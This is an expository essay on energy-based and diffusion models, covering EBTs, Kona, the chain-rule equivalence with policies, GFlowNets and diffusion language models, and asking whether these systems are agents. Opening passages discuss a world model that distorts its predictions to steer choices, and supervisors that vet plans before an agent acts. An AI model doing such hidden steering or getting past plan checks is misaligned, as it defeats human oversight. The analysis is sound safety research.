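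An image of this kind can only show what the representation contains. At the higher levels of *H-JEPA*, an inspector would see where the robot was going but not what its legs were doing, and might not see the independently moving object at all. A reader of the commentary objected more generally that the world model is still a large mass of learned numbers, and that knowing a number is a "cost" doesn't tell anyone which outcomes the network has learned to give a high cost.

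The advantage also depends on each module performing only its intended function. If training produced a world model that distorted its predictions to steer the agent's choices, the plans would no longer show what the system was optimizing. Some readers thought this less likely in LeCun's design than in a single large network, because the system already contains a planner, which reduces the pressure for training to produce a hidden one. Nobody has tested this on a planner capable enough for such distortion to be a concern.

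According to the commentary, such agents would remain dangerous even if people could read their plans. The drives would be fairly simple and the world model very capable, so designers might not be able to tell in advance what the agent would do. They would have to rely on testing it in hostile simulations and on a supervising system that stops it when a plan looks suspicious. V-JEPA 2-AC takes 16 seconds to plan each action, which would give a supervisor time to check the plan. A faster agent would leave less time, and in Mode 1 it would act without making a plan that the supervisor could check.

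## Energy-based models that search for answers instead of actions

LeCun's planner searches for low-energy actions, which a robot then carries out. The same kind of search can instead find an answer, such as the next word of a text or the missing digits of a Sudoku, and then stop. The answer has no effect on the world until somebody uses it, so if energy minimization ever avoids agency, it should do so here.

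### Predicting the next word by gradient descent

*Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues, 2025) presents a language model that works this way. An ordinary language model reads the text so far and outputs a probability for every possible next token in one pass. An Energy-Based Transformer (EBT) takes the text so far and a candidate set of these probabilities, and outputs a single number, the energy, which is low when the two fit. The candidate starts random, and gradient descent adjusts it step by step to lower the energy.

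Suppose the text so far is "The dog chased the" and only "cat" or "moon" can follow. Let q be the candidate's probability for "cat", and suppose the trained network gives the candidate an energy of 4(q − 0.9)². Starting from q = 0.5 with a step size of 0.05, gradient descent moves q to 0.66, then 0.76, then 0.81, and q eventually settles at 0.9.

During training, the network refines a random candidate for a few steps, and the training program compares the result with the token that came next in the text. The program then adjusts the network so that the same descent would end closer to that token. This doesn't require a target energy for each candidate. The text comes from a fixed collection, so this fits the training thesis.

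The language version still writes one token at a time and begins a new descent for each. *NRGPT* (2025) describes another energy-based model that also works token by token. So a system can minimize energy without generating its whole output together. Gladstone and colleagues also trained an image version that refines all parts of a picture together. It removed noise better than a diffusion model did, with 1 per cent of the passes through the network.

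The dog example limits the earlier conclusion that the imitation thesis has very little support for systems that minimize energy. That conclusion still holds for a system that minimizes energy over whole texts. In the dog example, though, the lowest-energy candidate is a forecast, 90 per cent "cat" and 10 per cent "moon", and the system still has to draw a word from it, so the text it writes can be as typical of the data as any other language model's.

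### More training and more steps

Gladstone and colleagues compared EBTs with Transformer++, a standard recipe for language models. As they increased the data, model size or computing power, the EBTs' errors fell up to 35 per cent faster than Transformer++'s. The advantage was large for data and slight for model size and computing power.

Despite its higher rate of improvement, the EBT predicted text from its training corpus less well than Transformer++ in one comparison with identical training setups, with a perplexity of 33.4 against 31.4 (lower is better). It did better on three of four other datasets, including school mathematics problems, where it scored 43.3 against 49.6. The largest EBT had 800 million parameters, which is small for a language model, and an EBT takes more computation to train and run than an ordinary model of the same size. Gladstone and colleagues expect EBTs to outperform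 ordinary models at commercial scale, but they are extrapolating from these smaller models.

Extra computation at run time improved the EBTs' predictions by up to 29 per cent on text unlike their training data. Transformer++ did not improve, because it cannot use more computation on a single token. Larger language models get around this by writing out intermediate steps, but the models in this comparison were too small to benefit from that.

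More search didn't always help. On a test of matching brackets, extra steps improved the standard EBT's predictions by 7 per cent, and refining several candidates and keeping the one with the lowest energy raised the gain to 19 per cent. But when Gladstone and colleagues trained a version without varying the step size, extra steps made its predictions about 1.5 per cent worse. If the energy kept falling as the predictions got worse, this was a mild case of overoptimization.

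"Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers" argues that an EBT avoids the trouble with pairing a generator with a separate judge, because one network does both jobs. This is plausible, since training shapes the energy along the same kind of path that the search later follows. But the paper's test of how the benefit of picking the best candidate grows with training used only five candidates. A search as wide as V-JEPA 2-AC's would have many more chances to find the network's mistakes.

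### Kona and its Sudoku scores

The best-known commercial system of this kind is Kona, from the start-up Logical Intelligence. According to the company's *Energy-Based Models for Reasoning, LLMs for the Interface* (2026), Kona produces a complete reasoning trace (all the intermediate steps of a solution) and assigns it an energy. It can also score an unfinished trace, find which step broke a rule and revise that step without starting again. If this is accurate, Kona generates whole outputs, unlike the EBT language model.

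LeCun chairs the technical research board of Logical Intelligence. In the company's January 2026 announcement, he said that true reasoning should be formulated as an optimization problem and that the company was the first to turn this idea into products. Its founder, Eve Bodnia, said in the same announcement that Kona showed "the first credible signs of AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The company offered a public Sudoku demonstration as evidence.

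Logical Intelligence's *What Sudoku Reveals About AI Reasoning Architectures* (2026) gives the results after about a week. Kona solved 96.2 per cent of hard puzzles, in 0.3 seconds on average. The language models it competed against solved 2 per cent overall, and the best, GPT-5.2, solved 6.9 per cent. The company had stopped the language models from running code, because they would have written a short program to solve the puzzles. It says that Kona learned the rules without seeing solved puzzles, but gives few details of the training.

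These are the company's own figures, and nobody seems to have published an independent test of Kona. The language models' failure is evidence about how they reason in words, but a customer would let them run code, so it doesn't show what a customer could get from them. The company also overstates its case when it calls the failure an inherent limitation of models that write token by token, because such a model can in principle represent the same distribution over texts as an energy function.

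In May 2026, Logical Intelligence announced that Aleph, its coding agent, had solved 668 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of formally stated mathematics problems. The company also reported a perfect score on Verina, a test of writing programs with proofs that they are correct, and said that Verina's developers had confirmed the score. But Aleph coordinates Kona with language models and other tools, so its scores don't show how much Kona contributes.

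Solving Sudoku is weak evidence that a system is close to general intelligence. *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000× Faster than Looped Models* (Hoover, Blayney and Whittington, 2026) revives a kind of energy function from the 1980s that adds up a cost for every pair of cells. The search keeps the clues fixed, fills the other cells with random digits and changes one cell at a time, mostly in ways that lower the energy. After 0.04 seconds of training on solved puzzles, the system solved 99.996 per cent of Sudoku-Extreme, a standard set of very hard puzzles. A version with a single weight, which the researchers set by hand from the rules, solved all of them, and it is clearly not close to general intelligence. The researchers warn against using such puzzles to judge whether a method will work on harder problems. Their puzzles are not the ones in Kona's demonstration, so the percentages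 aren't directly comparable.

### Strong optimization of a grid

A Sudoku with 25 clues has 56 empty cells, and there are about 3 × 10⁵³ ways to fill them with digits, only one of which is correct. By Yudkowsky's measure, a program that finds it is an extremely powerful optimizer, but nobody has any reason to fear the program, because its target is a property of the grid.

Kenton and colleagues' test for agency, which is whether a system would change its output if that output had different effects, gives the same result. If someone connected the solver to a door that opens whenever the top left digit is a 7, the solver would fill in the same grid as before. Changing the rules of Sudoku would change the grid, but the rules are part of the question, not an effect of the answer.

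An EBT is a more awkward case for the 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer, which requires only an internal search for outputs that do well on an internal objective. An EBT runs such a search for every token, but its objective is how well a forecast fits the text so far, so the search gives no reason to expect the model to steer events. Any agency in the text would come from the people whose writing the model imitates, as with other language models.

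Searching harder is also safe in Sudoku because the hand-set energy is exact. It counts broken rules, so it reaches zero when the grid is correct and only then, and the search can stop there. A learned energy isn't guaranteed to be exact. In *Energy-Based Reasoners*, Chen, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) trained a small network whose energy guides the search, determines when it stops and selects the best of several attempts. With five attempts per puzzle, the network solved 99.9 per cent of Sudoku-Extreme but only 88.3 per cent of a set of hard mazes, barely more than the 87.4 per cent it solved with one. A wrong path through a maze is harmless and can be checked by following it, but mistakes about what will happen in the world are harder to see.

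### From a consistent schedule to a profitable one

Suppose a bakery uses an energy-based solver to plan its week. The energy counts broken rules, such as two batches in one oven at the same time or a baker in two places at once. Schedule A leaves Monday afternoon free for servicing the ovens, and schedule B fills that time with baking. Neither breaks a rule, so both have zero energy, and the solver returns whichever it reaches first.

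The owner then adds a second network that predicts the week's profit, and changes the energy to

E(schedule) = 10,000 × (broken rules) − (predicted profit).

The network predicts a profit of 5,000 for A and 5,300 for B, so the solver now chooses B. But the network learned from weekly sales and leaves out breakdowns. If skipping the service adds a 20 per cent chance of a breakdown that costs 4,000, B's expected profit is only 4,500. Checking the schedule against the rules would not reveal this problem, because the schedule satisfies them all.

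Suppose customers stop buying bread on Monday afternoons, and the owner updates the prediction for B to 4,900. The first solver is unaffected, while the second switches to A because the effects of its schedules have changed. If the bakery instead earned a fixed fee whatever it baked, the profit term would be the same for every schedule and the second solver would not switch in response to the update. Kenton and colleagues ask for this control. The second solver therefore behaves like an agent in their sense, at least when someone keeps its predictions up to date. The two solvers differ by one term in the energy, though both may use the same search and produce the whole schedule at once.

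The new term also removes the natural stopping point. No schedule can break fewer than zero rules, but a higher predicted profit is always better, so the search can continue indefinitely. A longer search is more likely to find a schedule that scores well only because its profit is overestimated. The owner could restore a stopping point by accepting any consistent schedule with a predicted profit above 4,800. The choice of schedule would still depend on predicted effects, but the solver would no longer maximize predicted profit.

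Logical Intelligence doesn't make this distinction. It describes low energy as "more consistent with constraints / objectives", calls reasoning traces "current plans", and says that proofs, chip design, robotics and scheduling all have the same structure. This is a fair description of the search. *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Diffusion* reports good results from one energy-based method on Sudoku, path finding and planning tasks. But unlike a proof, which is finished once it is valid, a robot's plan succeeds only if the world responds as predicted.

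Even the first solver's answers have effects once people act on them. It might give one baker every night shift, but only by chance, because nothing in its energy favours or opposes that. People can also select for effects from outside the solver. The owner might generate a hundred consistent schedules and keep the most profitable, or the software company might retrain the solver on schedules that made its customers money. The training thesis would no longer apply to the retrained solver, even if its energy still had no term for profit.

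An answer can also be a program that acts after the search has ended. Suppose a solver has to write software that keeps the pressure in a tank between two limits, and prove that it does so. The proof's validity is a property of the answer, as correctness is in Sudoku. But the finished program reads a sensor, opens a valve and reads the sensor again, so the search has produced a system that acts, even though the search itself took no actions. If the specification were more ambitious and the program more capable, Bensinger's argument that the danger lies in plans themselves would apply, however harmless the search was. The proof helps only with what the specification covers. If the specification assumes that the sensor works, the proof guarantees nothing when the sensor sticks.

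Logical Intelligence wants Kona to fill a role between finding answers and choosing actions. According to its product page, *Kona 1.0*, software that controls physical assets or financial risk needs a separate layer to decide which actions to allow, and Kona is meant to be that layer. To decide whether opening a switch is safe for a power grid, Kona would need an energy function that scores the predicted effects on the grid. Kona would optimize only weakly if it just accepted or rejected other systems' proposals. But an operator could turn the same energy function into a planner by asking Kona to find the lowest-energy action.

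## Converting a whole-sequence model into a step-by-step policy

The chain rule of probability converts any model of whole texts into a policy that picks one token at a time and writes each text exactly as often as the original model would. This undermines the no-choices thesis, which holds that a model that generates its output as a whole is a different kind of system from one that makes a series of choices.

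### Four texts and their scores

Suppose a language has only the letters A and B, and every text is two letters long. An energy-based model gives each text a score, which is its negative energy. The probability of a text is proportional to exp(score).

| Text | Score | exp(score) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0 | 1 | 4.5% |
| AB | 0 | 1 | 4.5% |
| BA | 3 | 20.09 | 90.9% |
| BB | −5 | 0.007 | 0.03% |

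This model rates only finished texts. To get a policy that writes from left to right, we add up the probabilities of the texts that begin with each letter. The two that begin with B total about 91 per cent, so the policy writes B first that often. After a B, it writes A 99.97 per cent of the time, and after an A, it picks either letter with equal probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the two steps gives each text's probability in the table. This is the chain rule, and it works for texts of any length, with one factor for each token.

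The exact policy prefers to begin with B, even though texts that begin with B have an average score of −1 and those that begin with A have an average of 0. A policy that compared these averages would prefer A. The exact policy's first choice takes account of the second letter, which it also controls, and it will almost never write BB.

### The soft Bellman equation

Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, work out the general case. All of them are at Google DeepMind. Their conversion starts at the end of the text and works backwards. Let s be an unfinished text, y a possible next token, and r(s, y) the part of the score that the model gives for adding y to s. If the model scores only finished texts, r is zero until the last token. The policy then needs two quantities:

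q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(s followed by y)

V(s) = log of the sum of exp(q(s, y)) over all possible next tokens y

V is zero once the text is finished. The policy writes y with probability proportional to exp(q(s, y)). In the example, V is log 2 = 0.69 after an A and log 20.09 = 3.00 after a B. The probability of writing B is therefore exp(3.00) / (exp(3.00) + exp(0.69)) = 0.91, as before.

The conversion also works in the other direction. For any autoregressive model, adding up the log-probabilities of a text's tokens gives a score for the whole text. The two-letter policy gives BA a total of −0.10 and AA a total of −3.10, which differ by 3, just as the original scores did. Shifting every score by the same amount does not change the probabilities.

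The formula for q is a case of the soft Bellman equation from reinforcement learning. In the ordinary Bellman equation, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the value of the best option afterwards. The soft version replaces the value of the best option with the logarithm of a sum, which is close to that value when one option is far ahead and higher when several are good. The soft version applies when the goal is to maximize score plus entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's outputs are. A policy that always writes BA has an average score of 3 and no entropy. The exact policy has an average score of 2.73 and an entropy of 0.37, for a total of 3.10, which is the highest any policy can reach. Sampling from an energy-based model therefore produces the same outputs as following a policy that maximizes score plus entropy.

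Chatbot developers already rely on this connection. When they fine-tune a model with reinforcement learning, they usually penalize it for departing from the earlier model. As with Diffuser's formula, the best possible result is the earlier model's distribution multiplied by exp(reward), which defines an energy-based model over whole answers. Blondel and colleagues therefore describe this kind of fine-tuning as distilling an energy-based model into an autoregressive one, where the second model learns to imitate the first.

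Earlier work contains parts of this idea. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) notes that an autoregressive model is a policy whose actions are symbols and whose states are unfinished texts. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) compares distillation to "compiling system 2 into system 1", or turning slow deliberation into quick reaction. LeCun's Mode 1 network similarly learns to copy actions that the agent first found by search.

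### What the conversion doesn't settle

The equivalence is between distributions and ignores how much computation the conversion takes. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and writes texts of ten tokens. An exact conversion from energies to a policy has to sum over about 10⁴⁷ texts, while converting back takes only about 500,000 numbers for each text. *Why Energy-Based Models?* (Miranda, 2026) contrasts autoregressive models, which normalize one token at a time, with energy-based models, whose total Z is a single sum over all possible texts.

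Training can avoid the exact conversion. Blondel and colleagues prove that if both kinds of model can represent any function and learn from the same texts, the best fit each can achieve is the same. They tested this on very small artificial languages, for which a computer can calculate Z exactly. A network that saw whole texts and one that saw only the preceding tokens reached the same minimum error, and their errors stayed close throughout training. These results are good support for the theorem but little evidence about models the size of a commercial chatbot.

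A real network only approximates q. Blondel and colleagues show that the resulting divergence from the energy-based model is at most 2 × T × ε, where T is the maximum length of the text and ε is the largest error in q. With 1,000 tokens and a largest error of 0.01, the bound is 20, so the two distributions could still be very different.

The policy may also be much harder to learn than the score. Checking a finished Sudoku takes a few simple comparisons, but a policy has to account for the rest of the puzzle to write the first missing digit correctly. Blondel and colleagues acknowledge that the policy's network has to learn both the immediate score and the value of all possible continuations from only the text so far. They leave a formal comparison between learning the policy and learning the score to future work.

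This affects a dispute about whether next-token models can plan. In 2024, Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan argued that next-token training doesn't teach models to look ahead, so they fail at planning. Blondel and colleagues reply that the perfect solution to that training objective includes lookahead, so the failures must come from training that doesn't reach it. If they are right, better training could help without a change of objective, though a model that hasn't reached the solution still plans badly.

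The equivalence also doesn't show what happens inside a network. According to a plain-language summary of *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, a perfect next-word predictor acts "as if it had planned out its entire response in advance", but acting this way doesn't require planning. A network trained on many texts from the two-letter language could learn to start with B 91 per cent of the time from how often B comes first, without representing the second letter. Another program could search all four texts each time and reach the same 91 per cent. Only experiments on a trained network can show which of these it resembles.

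The conversion therefore preserves any safety-relevant property that depends only on how often a system produces each output. If a whole-text model writes hostile code in one answer out of a thousand, so does the exact policy. The two could still differ in other ways. For example, a person watching the policy could stop it halfway through a sentence, while a whole-text model might show nothing readable until it had nearly finished.

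### Denoising steps as actions

The chain rule divides a text into positions, but engineers can also divide generation into denoising steps and treat each step as an action. Black and colleagues did this when they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion. Standard reinforcement learning methods require the probability that the generator would produce a given image. Nobody can calculate that exactly, because a vast number of denoising paths can end in the same image. But each step is sampled from a bell curve centred on the network's output, so its probability is easy to calculate.

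Denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO) treats the half-finished image, the prompt and the step number as the state, and the next, slightly less noisy image as the action. The reward is zero until the image is finished, and then equals the image's score. Suppose that at one step the model's distribution for one pixel is centred on 2.0 and the random draw is 2.6. Training moves the centre towards 2.6 in similar states if the finished image scores better than usual for its prompt, and away from 2.6 if it scores worse. DDPO does this for all 50 steps.

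Black and colleagues compared DDPO with reward-weighted regression, which treats the whole image as one action. That method generates images and then trains the model on them, giving more weight to those with higher scores. They used three scores: how small the image file was, how large it was, and how attractive the image was according to a network trained on 176,000 human ratings. DDPO reached higher scores on all three with the same number of evaluations. But both methods trained the same generator to raise the score of the finished image. Dividing the process into steps made the probabilities exact, which helped the training, but it didn't change how the generator ran afterwards.

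Fine-tuning the image generator for attractiveness shifted its output from realistic images to artistic drawings. For the prompt "wolf", the average rating rose from 5.95 to 6.63 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 6.14 for a form of guidance. In another experiment, a vision-language model described each image, and the score measured how well the description matched the prompt. Before fine-tuning, the generator never produced "a dolphin riding a bike". Training on many prompts together improved such images, and the improvement extended to animals and activities not in the training prompts, such as a duck taking an exam.

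The generator took the same kind of denoising steps before and after this training, but the training selected its steps for the score they led to. *Diffusion Models and Policy Gradients Share a Common Structure*, a blog post, also describes ordinary denoising as a policy over actions, but adds that it involves no reward signal or exploration. So if the fine-tuned generator is closer to being an agent than the original, the reason is the reward.

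Li and Chen (2025), in *Unifying Model Predictive Path Integral Control, Reinforcement Learning, and Diffusion Models*, reach a similar conclusion from robotics. Path integral control improves a plan by trying random variations and averaging them, with more weight on the lower-cost ones. If an action is 0, and the variations +1 and −1 have costs of 1 and 3, the weights are proportional to exp(−1) and exp(−3), and the action moves to 0.76. Li and Chen show that this is equivalent to gradient ascent on a smoothed energy function, which in their paper is higher for better plans. A denoising step in diffusion makes the same kind of update, usually with added noise. They can also put a standard reinforcement learning method into this form, but only by changing its objective to the exponential of the reward. Ordinary diffusion moves toward plans that are likely under its training data, whereas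 the other two methods move toward plans with low cost or high reward. Guided planners such as Diffuser use both the data and a cost or reward.

### How many actions are in one answer?

Researchers have since applied reinforcement learning to diffusion language models, and they disagree about what counts as an action. Most of these experiments use LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model that starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over many passes.

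In *d1*, Zhao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) were the first to use this kind of training on a large model that fills in blanks. They began by training the model, LLaDA, on 1,000 worked solutions. LLaDA then wrote several answers to each new question, and training made the better-than-average ones more likely. With answers of up to 256 tokens, accuracy rose from 76.7 to 81.1 per cent on school mathematics problems, from 6.7 to 16.7 per cent on small Sudokus, and from 19.5 to 32.0 per cent on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target.

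d1 assigns the reward to individual tokens rather than treating each denoising step as an action, as DDPO does. d1 estimates each token's probability in a single pass, as if the model filled in all the blanks at once and independently. This is fast but inaccurate, because the words in a sentence depend on each other.

Ou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, argue that treating each token as a separate action is a mistake for such models. They treat the whole answer as one action and replace its exact probability, which nobody can calculate, with a lower bound. In a Sudoku experiment, training with this bound was stable when the whole answer was one action but collapsed when each token was a separate action. Their method raised LLaDA's accuracy by an average of 62 percentage points on Countdown and 70 on Sudoku across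 three answer lengths.

Zhan (2025), in *Simple Policy Gradients for Reasoning with Diffusion Language Models*, argues that approximating the probability of a whole answer biases the training. He instead treats the tokens filled in during each pass as an action, much as DDPO does for images. To save computation, his method trains on only a sample of the passes. It improved on the original LLaDA by 59 points on Countdown and 70 on Sudoku. Treating an answer as one action and treating it as many led to almost the same improvement, but the two studies ran separate evaluations, so these figures don't show which method is better.

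There are other ways to divide the process:

- In *MDPO* (2025), each denoising step is an action that predicts every blank token.
- In TraceRL, the method that *T* (2026) builds on, each token that becomes final is an action.
- In *Learning Unmasking Policies for Diffusion Language Models* (2025), an action decides only which blanks to fill in next.
- In *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the model chooses tokens for all the blanks and then chooses which of them to blank out again.
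- Kunde, Doudi and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion LLMs with Entropy-Guided Step Selection and Stepwise Advantages*, credit each step separately. They estimate its contribution by having the model complete the text in a single pass from there.

Researchers have the same freedom with ordinary chatbots. Zhan notes that they usually describe chatbot training as a one-step problem, in which the prompt is the state and the complete answer is the action. They can do this because the chain rule gives the probability of the complete answer. An autoregressive model, the standard example of sequential generation, can therefore be described as making a single choice, while a diffusion model can be described as making hundreds. Researchers choose the description that makes the probabilities easiest to estimate.

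### GFlowNets

GFlowNets, which Emmanuel Bengio, Yoshua Bengio and others introduced in 2021, are the reverse case. A GFlowNet builds an object step by step, such as a molecule one fragment at a time, and learns from a reward. But it is trained to sample finished objects with probabilities proportional to their rewards, as an energy-based model does.

Picture this as water flowing through pipes. In the two-letter language, let the reward for each text be exp(score), so that AA must receive 1 litre, AB 1 litre, BA 20.09 litres and BB 0.007 litres. The pipe to A must then carry 2 litres and the pipe to B about 20.09. A policy that chooses each letter in proportion to the flow writes B first 91 per cent of the time. The flow through an unfinished text is exp(V), and Blondel and colleagues note that the rules for keeping the flows consistent play the same role as the soft Bellman equation. Molecules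 need extra care because the same molecule can be built by adding its fragments in different orders, and the training must not count it once for every order.

A GFlowNet therefore has states, actions and a reward, yet it can produce the same outputs as a system that samples whole objects directly. As with the bakery's two solvers, whether the GFlowNet chooses those outputs for their effects depends on what the reward measures.

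### Feedback from the world

If the number of choices depends so much on the description, it can't by itself settle whether a system is an agent. A defender of the no-choices thesis can reply that some sequences include new information from the world, which no change of description can add or remove. For example, a robot moves its arm, detects that the cup has slipped, and reacts. When a model writes a token or takes a denoising step, it changes only its own unfinished output. The step may add random noise, but it provides no new information about the world.

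This difference changes the mathematics. Suppose the four scores from the two-letter language stay the same, but the system writes only the first letter and a fair coin decides the second. B now leads to a score of 3 or −5 with equal probability, which averages −1, while A always leads to 0. The soft Bellman equation takes an ordinary average over the coin's outcomes, so the best policy writes B only exp(−1) / (exp(−1) + exp(0)) = 27 per cent of the time. Weighting whole sequences by exp(score) would still give B 91 per cent of the time, because it treats the coin's result as something the system can also choose.

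The exact conversion between scores and policies therefore requires the system to control every step. A guided planner that generates states and actions together, as Diffuser does, can make the coin mistake when outcomes depend on chance, because guidance favours lucky outcomes as well as good actions. Observing and replanning can correct some of the damage afterwards.

Robotics researchers already distinguish denoising steps from steps taken in the environment. *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization* (2024) applies reinforcement learning to robot policies using two nested decision processes, with denoising steps in the inner one and the robot's interactions with its environment in the outer one. Diffuser's replanning loop has the same structure.

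The reply gives a good reason not to describe denoising as sequential decision-making in the ordinary sense, but it doesn't show that systems without feedback aren't agents. In the maze experiments, Diffuser made one plan and followed it without taking new observations, yet it went wherever the experimenters put the goal. A person who writes a single letter to persuade a judge also chooses the words for their effect, even if the judge never answers. Feedback isn't enough for agency either, since a thermostat receives it constantly and isn't an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition.

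Engineers could also remove the difference by giving the planner new information during generation. If a guidance function used a live camera feed, later denoising steps would respond to changes in the world. But they would respond to the planner's own actions only if the robot was already moving.

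## How diffusion language models write, and whether they plan ahead

A whole-text model and its exact left-to-right conversion produce any given text with the same probability. Real models are approximate, though, and the order in which they fix the words can affect what they learn. An autoregressive model generates the start of an answer before the end, while a diffusion language model can fix the end first. That could make the diffusion model better at planning ahead, and so more like an agent than the models it is supposed to improve on.

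### Filling in blanks

Most diffusion language models learn by masked diffusion, in which the noise takes the form of blanks. Training takes a text from a fixed collection, picks a number t between 0 and 1 at random, and blanks out each token with probability t. The network sees the remaining tokens on both sides of every blank and estimates how likely each possible token is to belong there. Training then lowers

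loss = −(1/t) × (sum over the blanks of log p(true token | visible tokens)).

Suppose the text is "the train leaves soon", t is 0.5, and the blanks fall on "train" and "soon". If the network gives "train" a probability of 0.2 and "soon" 0.4, the loss is 2 × (1.61 + 0.92) = 5.05. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) explains that the factor 1/t, here 2, compensates for the number of blanks, which grows with t. The loss averaged over all choices of t and blanks is never lower than −log p(text), so reducing it raises a lower bound on the text's probability. The training thesis applies here as it does to ordinary next-token training on a fixed collection.

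To write an answer, a program puts blanks after the prompt. In each pass, the model predicts a token for every blank. The program keeps the predictions with the highest probabilities and turns the others back into blanks, a step called low-confidence remasking. In the standard procedure, a kept token stays until the end, so the model mostly fills in text rather than revising it.

### New York and Los Angeles

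When a model fills several blanks in the same pass, it has to treat them as independent of each other, given the tokens it can already see. *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) expresses this independence as a product of probabilities, one for each position.

Suppose a model has to fill in two blanks, and in the training data the answer is "New York" half the time and "Los Angeles" the other half. The model should give "New" and "Los" equal probability for the first blank, and "York" and "Angeles" equal probability for the second. If it draws both words in one pass, each of the four combinations appears a quarter of the time, so half its answers are "New Angeles" or "Los York". More training can't fix this, because the probabilities for each blank are already correct.

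Choosing the most likely word for each blank doesn't always help either. If the data contain "Los Angeles" 40 per cent of the time and "New York" and "New Orleans" 30 per cent each, the most likely first word is "New" and the most likely second word is "Angeles". If the program keeps only "New", a second pass solves the problem, because the network then has "New" as input and no longer predicts "Angeles".

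Two passes can be enough for a much longer text. If ten unrelated sentences each contain one of the original two cities, filling in all twenty words in one pass gets every name right about once in a thousand attempts. Filling in the first word of every name in one pass and the second word in the next gets them all right, while an autoregressive model needs twenty passes. Diffusion saves time when parts of a text don't depend on each other, but saves little on an argument in which every step depends on the one before. The model then has to make its choices one after another, though not necessarily from left to right.

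### One block after another

Many diffusion language models divide the answer into blocks and work through them from left to right, finishing each block before starting the next. According to *Fast-Decoding Diffusion Language Models via Progress-Aware Confidence Schedules* (2025), LLaDA fills in one block at a time, while Dream, another open model, often works on all of the remaining answer.

Speed is one reason for using blocks. An autoregressive model can store and reuse its calculations for earlier tokens, since later tokens don't affect them. In LLaDA, every token can affect every other, so these calculations change with each pass. Once a block is finished, a program can store its results and reuse them.

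Researchers commonly have the model generate a 256-token answer in eight blocks of 32. With a block size of 1, the model generates text left to right, one token at a time, like an ordinary language model. Google's DiffusionGemma uses blocks of 256 tokens, so it generates an answer of 2,560 tokens in ten blocks and finishes the first before it starts the last. Such a model doesn't generate the whole answer at once, so any benefit from seeing the end early applies only within each block.

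### From LLaDA to Mercury 3

LLaDA showed in early 2025 that masked diffusion works at the size of an ordinary open chatbot. According to *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025), its developers trained it on 2.3 trillion tokens in a single run, without tuning the settings. *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025), a survey, reports that it roughly matched LLaMA-3 8B, an autoregressive model of the same size, on 15 standard tasks. It also beat GPT-4 at completing a poem in reverse order, which is hard for models trained only to continue a text. It still trailed the best autoregressive models, according to *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026), which presents a stronger successor of the same size.

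Dream's developers built it by fine-tuning Qwen2.5, an autoregressive model, to fill in blanks. Autoregressive and diffusion models are evidently close enough that further training can turn one into the other.

Three commercial developers also presented diffusion language models in 2025. The start-up Inception presented Mercury, which it calls the first proof that such models could serve commercial applications. Google DeepMind showed Gemini Diffusion, an experimental model. The third model, Seed Diffusion, was trained with reinforcement learning to generate text faster. By December, *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) had scaled the LLaDA line up to 100 billion parameters.

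In June 2026, *DiffusionGemma* (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026) announced Google's open diffusion model. The model starts from 256 random tokens instead of blanks and refines them over several passes. Inception released three new versions of Mercury the same year. The figures below are the developers' own, and come from The Decoder's *Google's new open model DiffusionGemma generates text from noise* and *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model*, and Inception's *Introducing Mercury 2.5* and *Diffusion at Scale*.

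| Model | Release | Tokens per second | Quality, according to its developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Diffusion | May 2025 | 1,479 | About level with Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite |
| Mercury 2 | February 2026 | 1,009 | Comparable to leading fast models |
| DiffusionGemma | June 2026 | 1,107 | Below the same-sized Gemma 4 on every quality test |
| Mercury 2.5 | September 2026 | 1,107 | Comparable to Claude Haiku 4.5 |
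| Mercury 3 | October 2026 | 1,068 | Level with or above GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 |

Inception compares Mercury with other companies' small, fast models, not with their best ones. The day after Mercury 3's release, Constantin (2026) noted in *Inception's Mercury 3* that no outside group had published a test of the model. Inception says that Mercury 3 is more than 40 times as large as the first Mercury and takes this as proof that diffusion models benefit from scale as autoregressive models do.

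Google's comparison is the most informative because DiffusionGemma builds on Gemma 4. DiffusionGemma writes about three and a half times as fast as the autoregressive Gemma 4 of the same size, which generates 303 tokens per second, but its text is worse. Google still recommends Gemma 4 when quality matters most. It also warns that DiffusionGemma can cost more to run on a busy cloud server, where an autoregressive model already keeps the processors occupied by handling many requests at once.

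### Countdown and Sudoku

Deciding the end of an output early should help most when a bad first step causes trouble only at the end. Ye, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Beyond Autoregression* by training small diffusion and autoregressive models on the same puzzles. For the number game Countdown, they compared two models with 85 million parameters each.

| Numbers to combine | Autoregressive | Diffusion |
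|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95.9% | 99.5% |
| 4 | 45.8% | 91.5% |
| 5 | 5.1% | 46.6% |

The autoregressive model could do the arithmetic, but it chose its first lines without regard to whether the target could still be reached. Asked to make 87 from 16, 4, 40 and 51, it wrote 51 − 40 = 11, then 16 × 4 = 64, then 11 + 64 = 87. The first two lines are correct but make the target unreachable, and the third is false. A solution is 16 / 4 = 4, 40 + 51 = 91, 91 − 4 = 87. On problems with four numbers, the model made arithmetic errors in 0.2 per cent of first lines, 7.2 per cent of second lines and 48.9 per cent of third lines.

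A diffusion model with 6 million parameters solved every Sudoku test puzzle, while the autoregressive model solved 20.7 per cent. Ye and colleagues also fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on the same puzzles, and it solved about a third.

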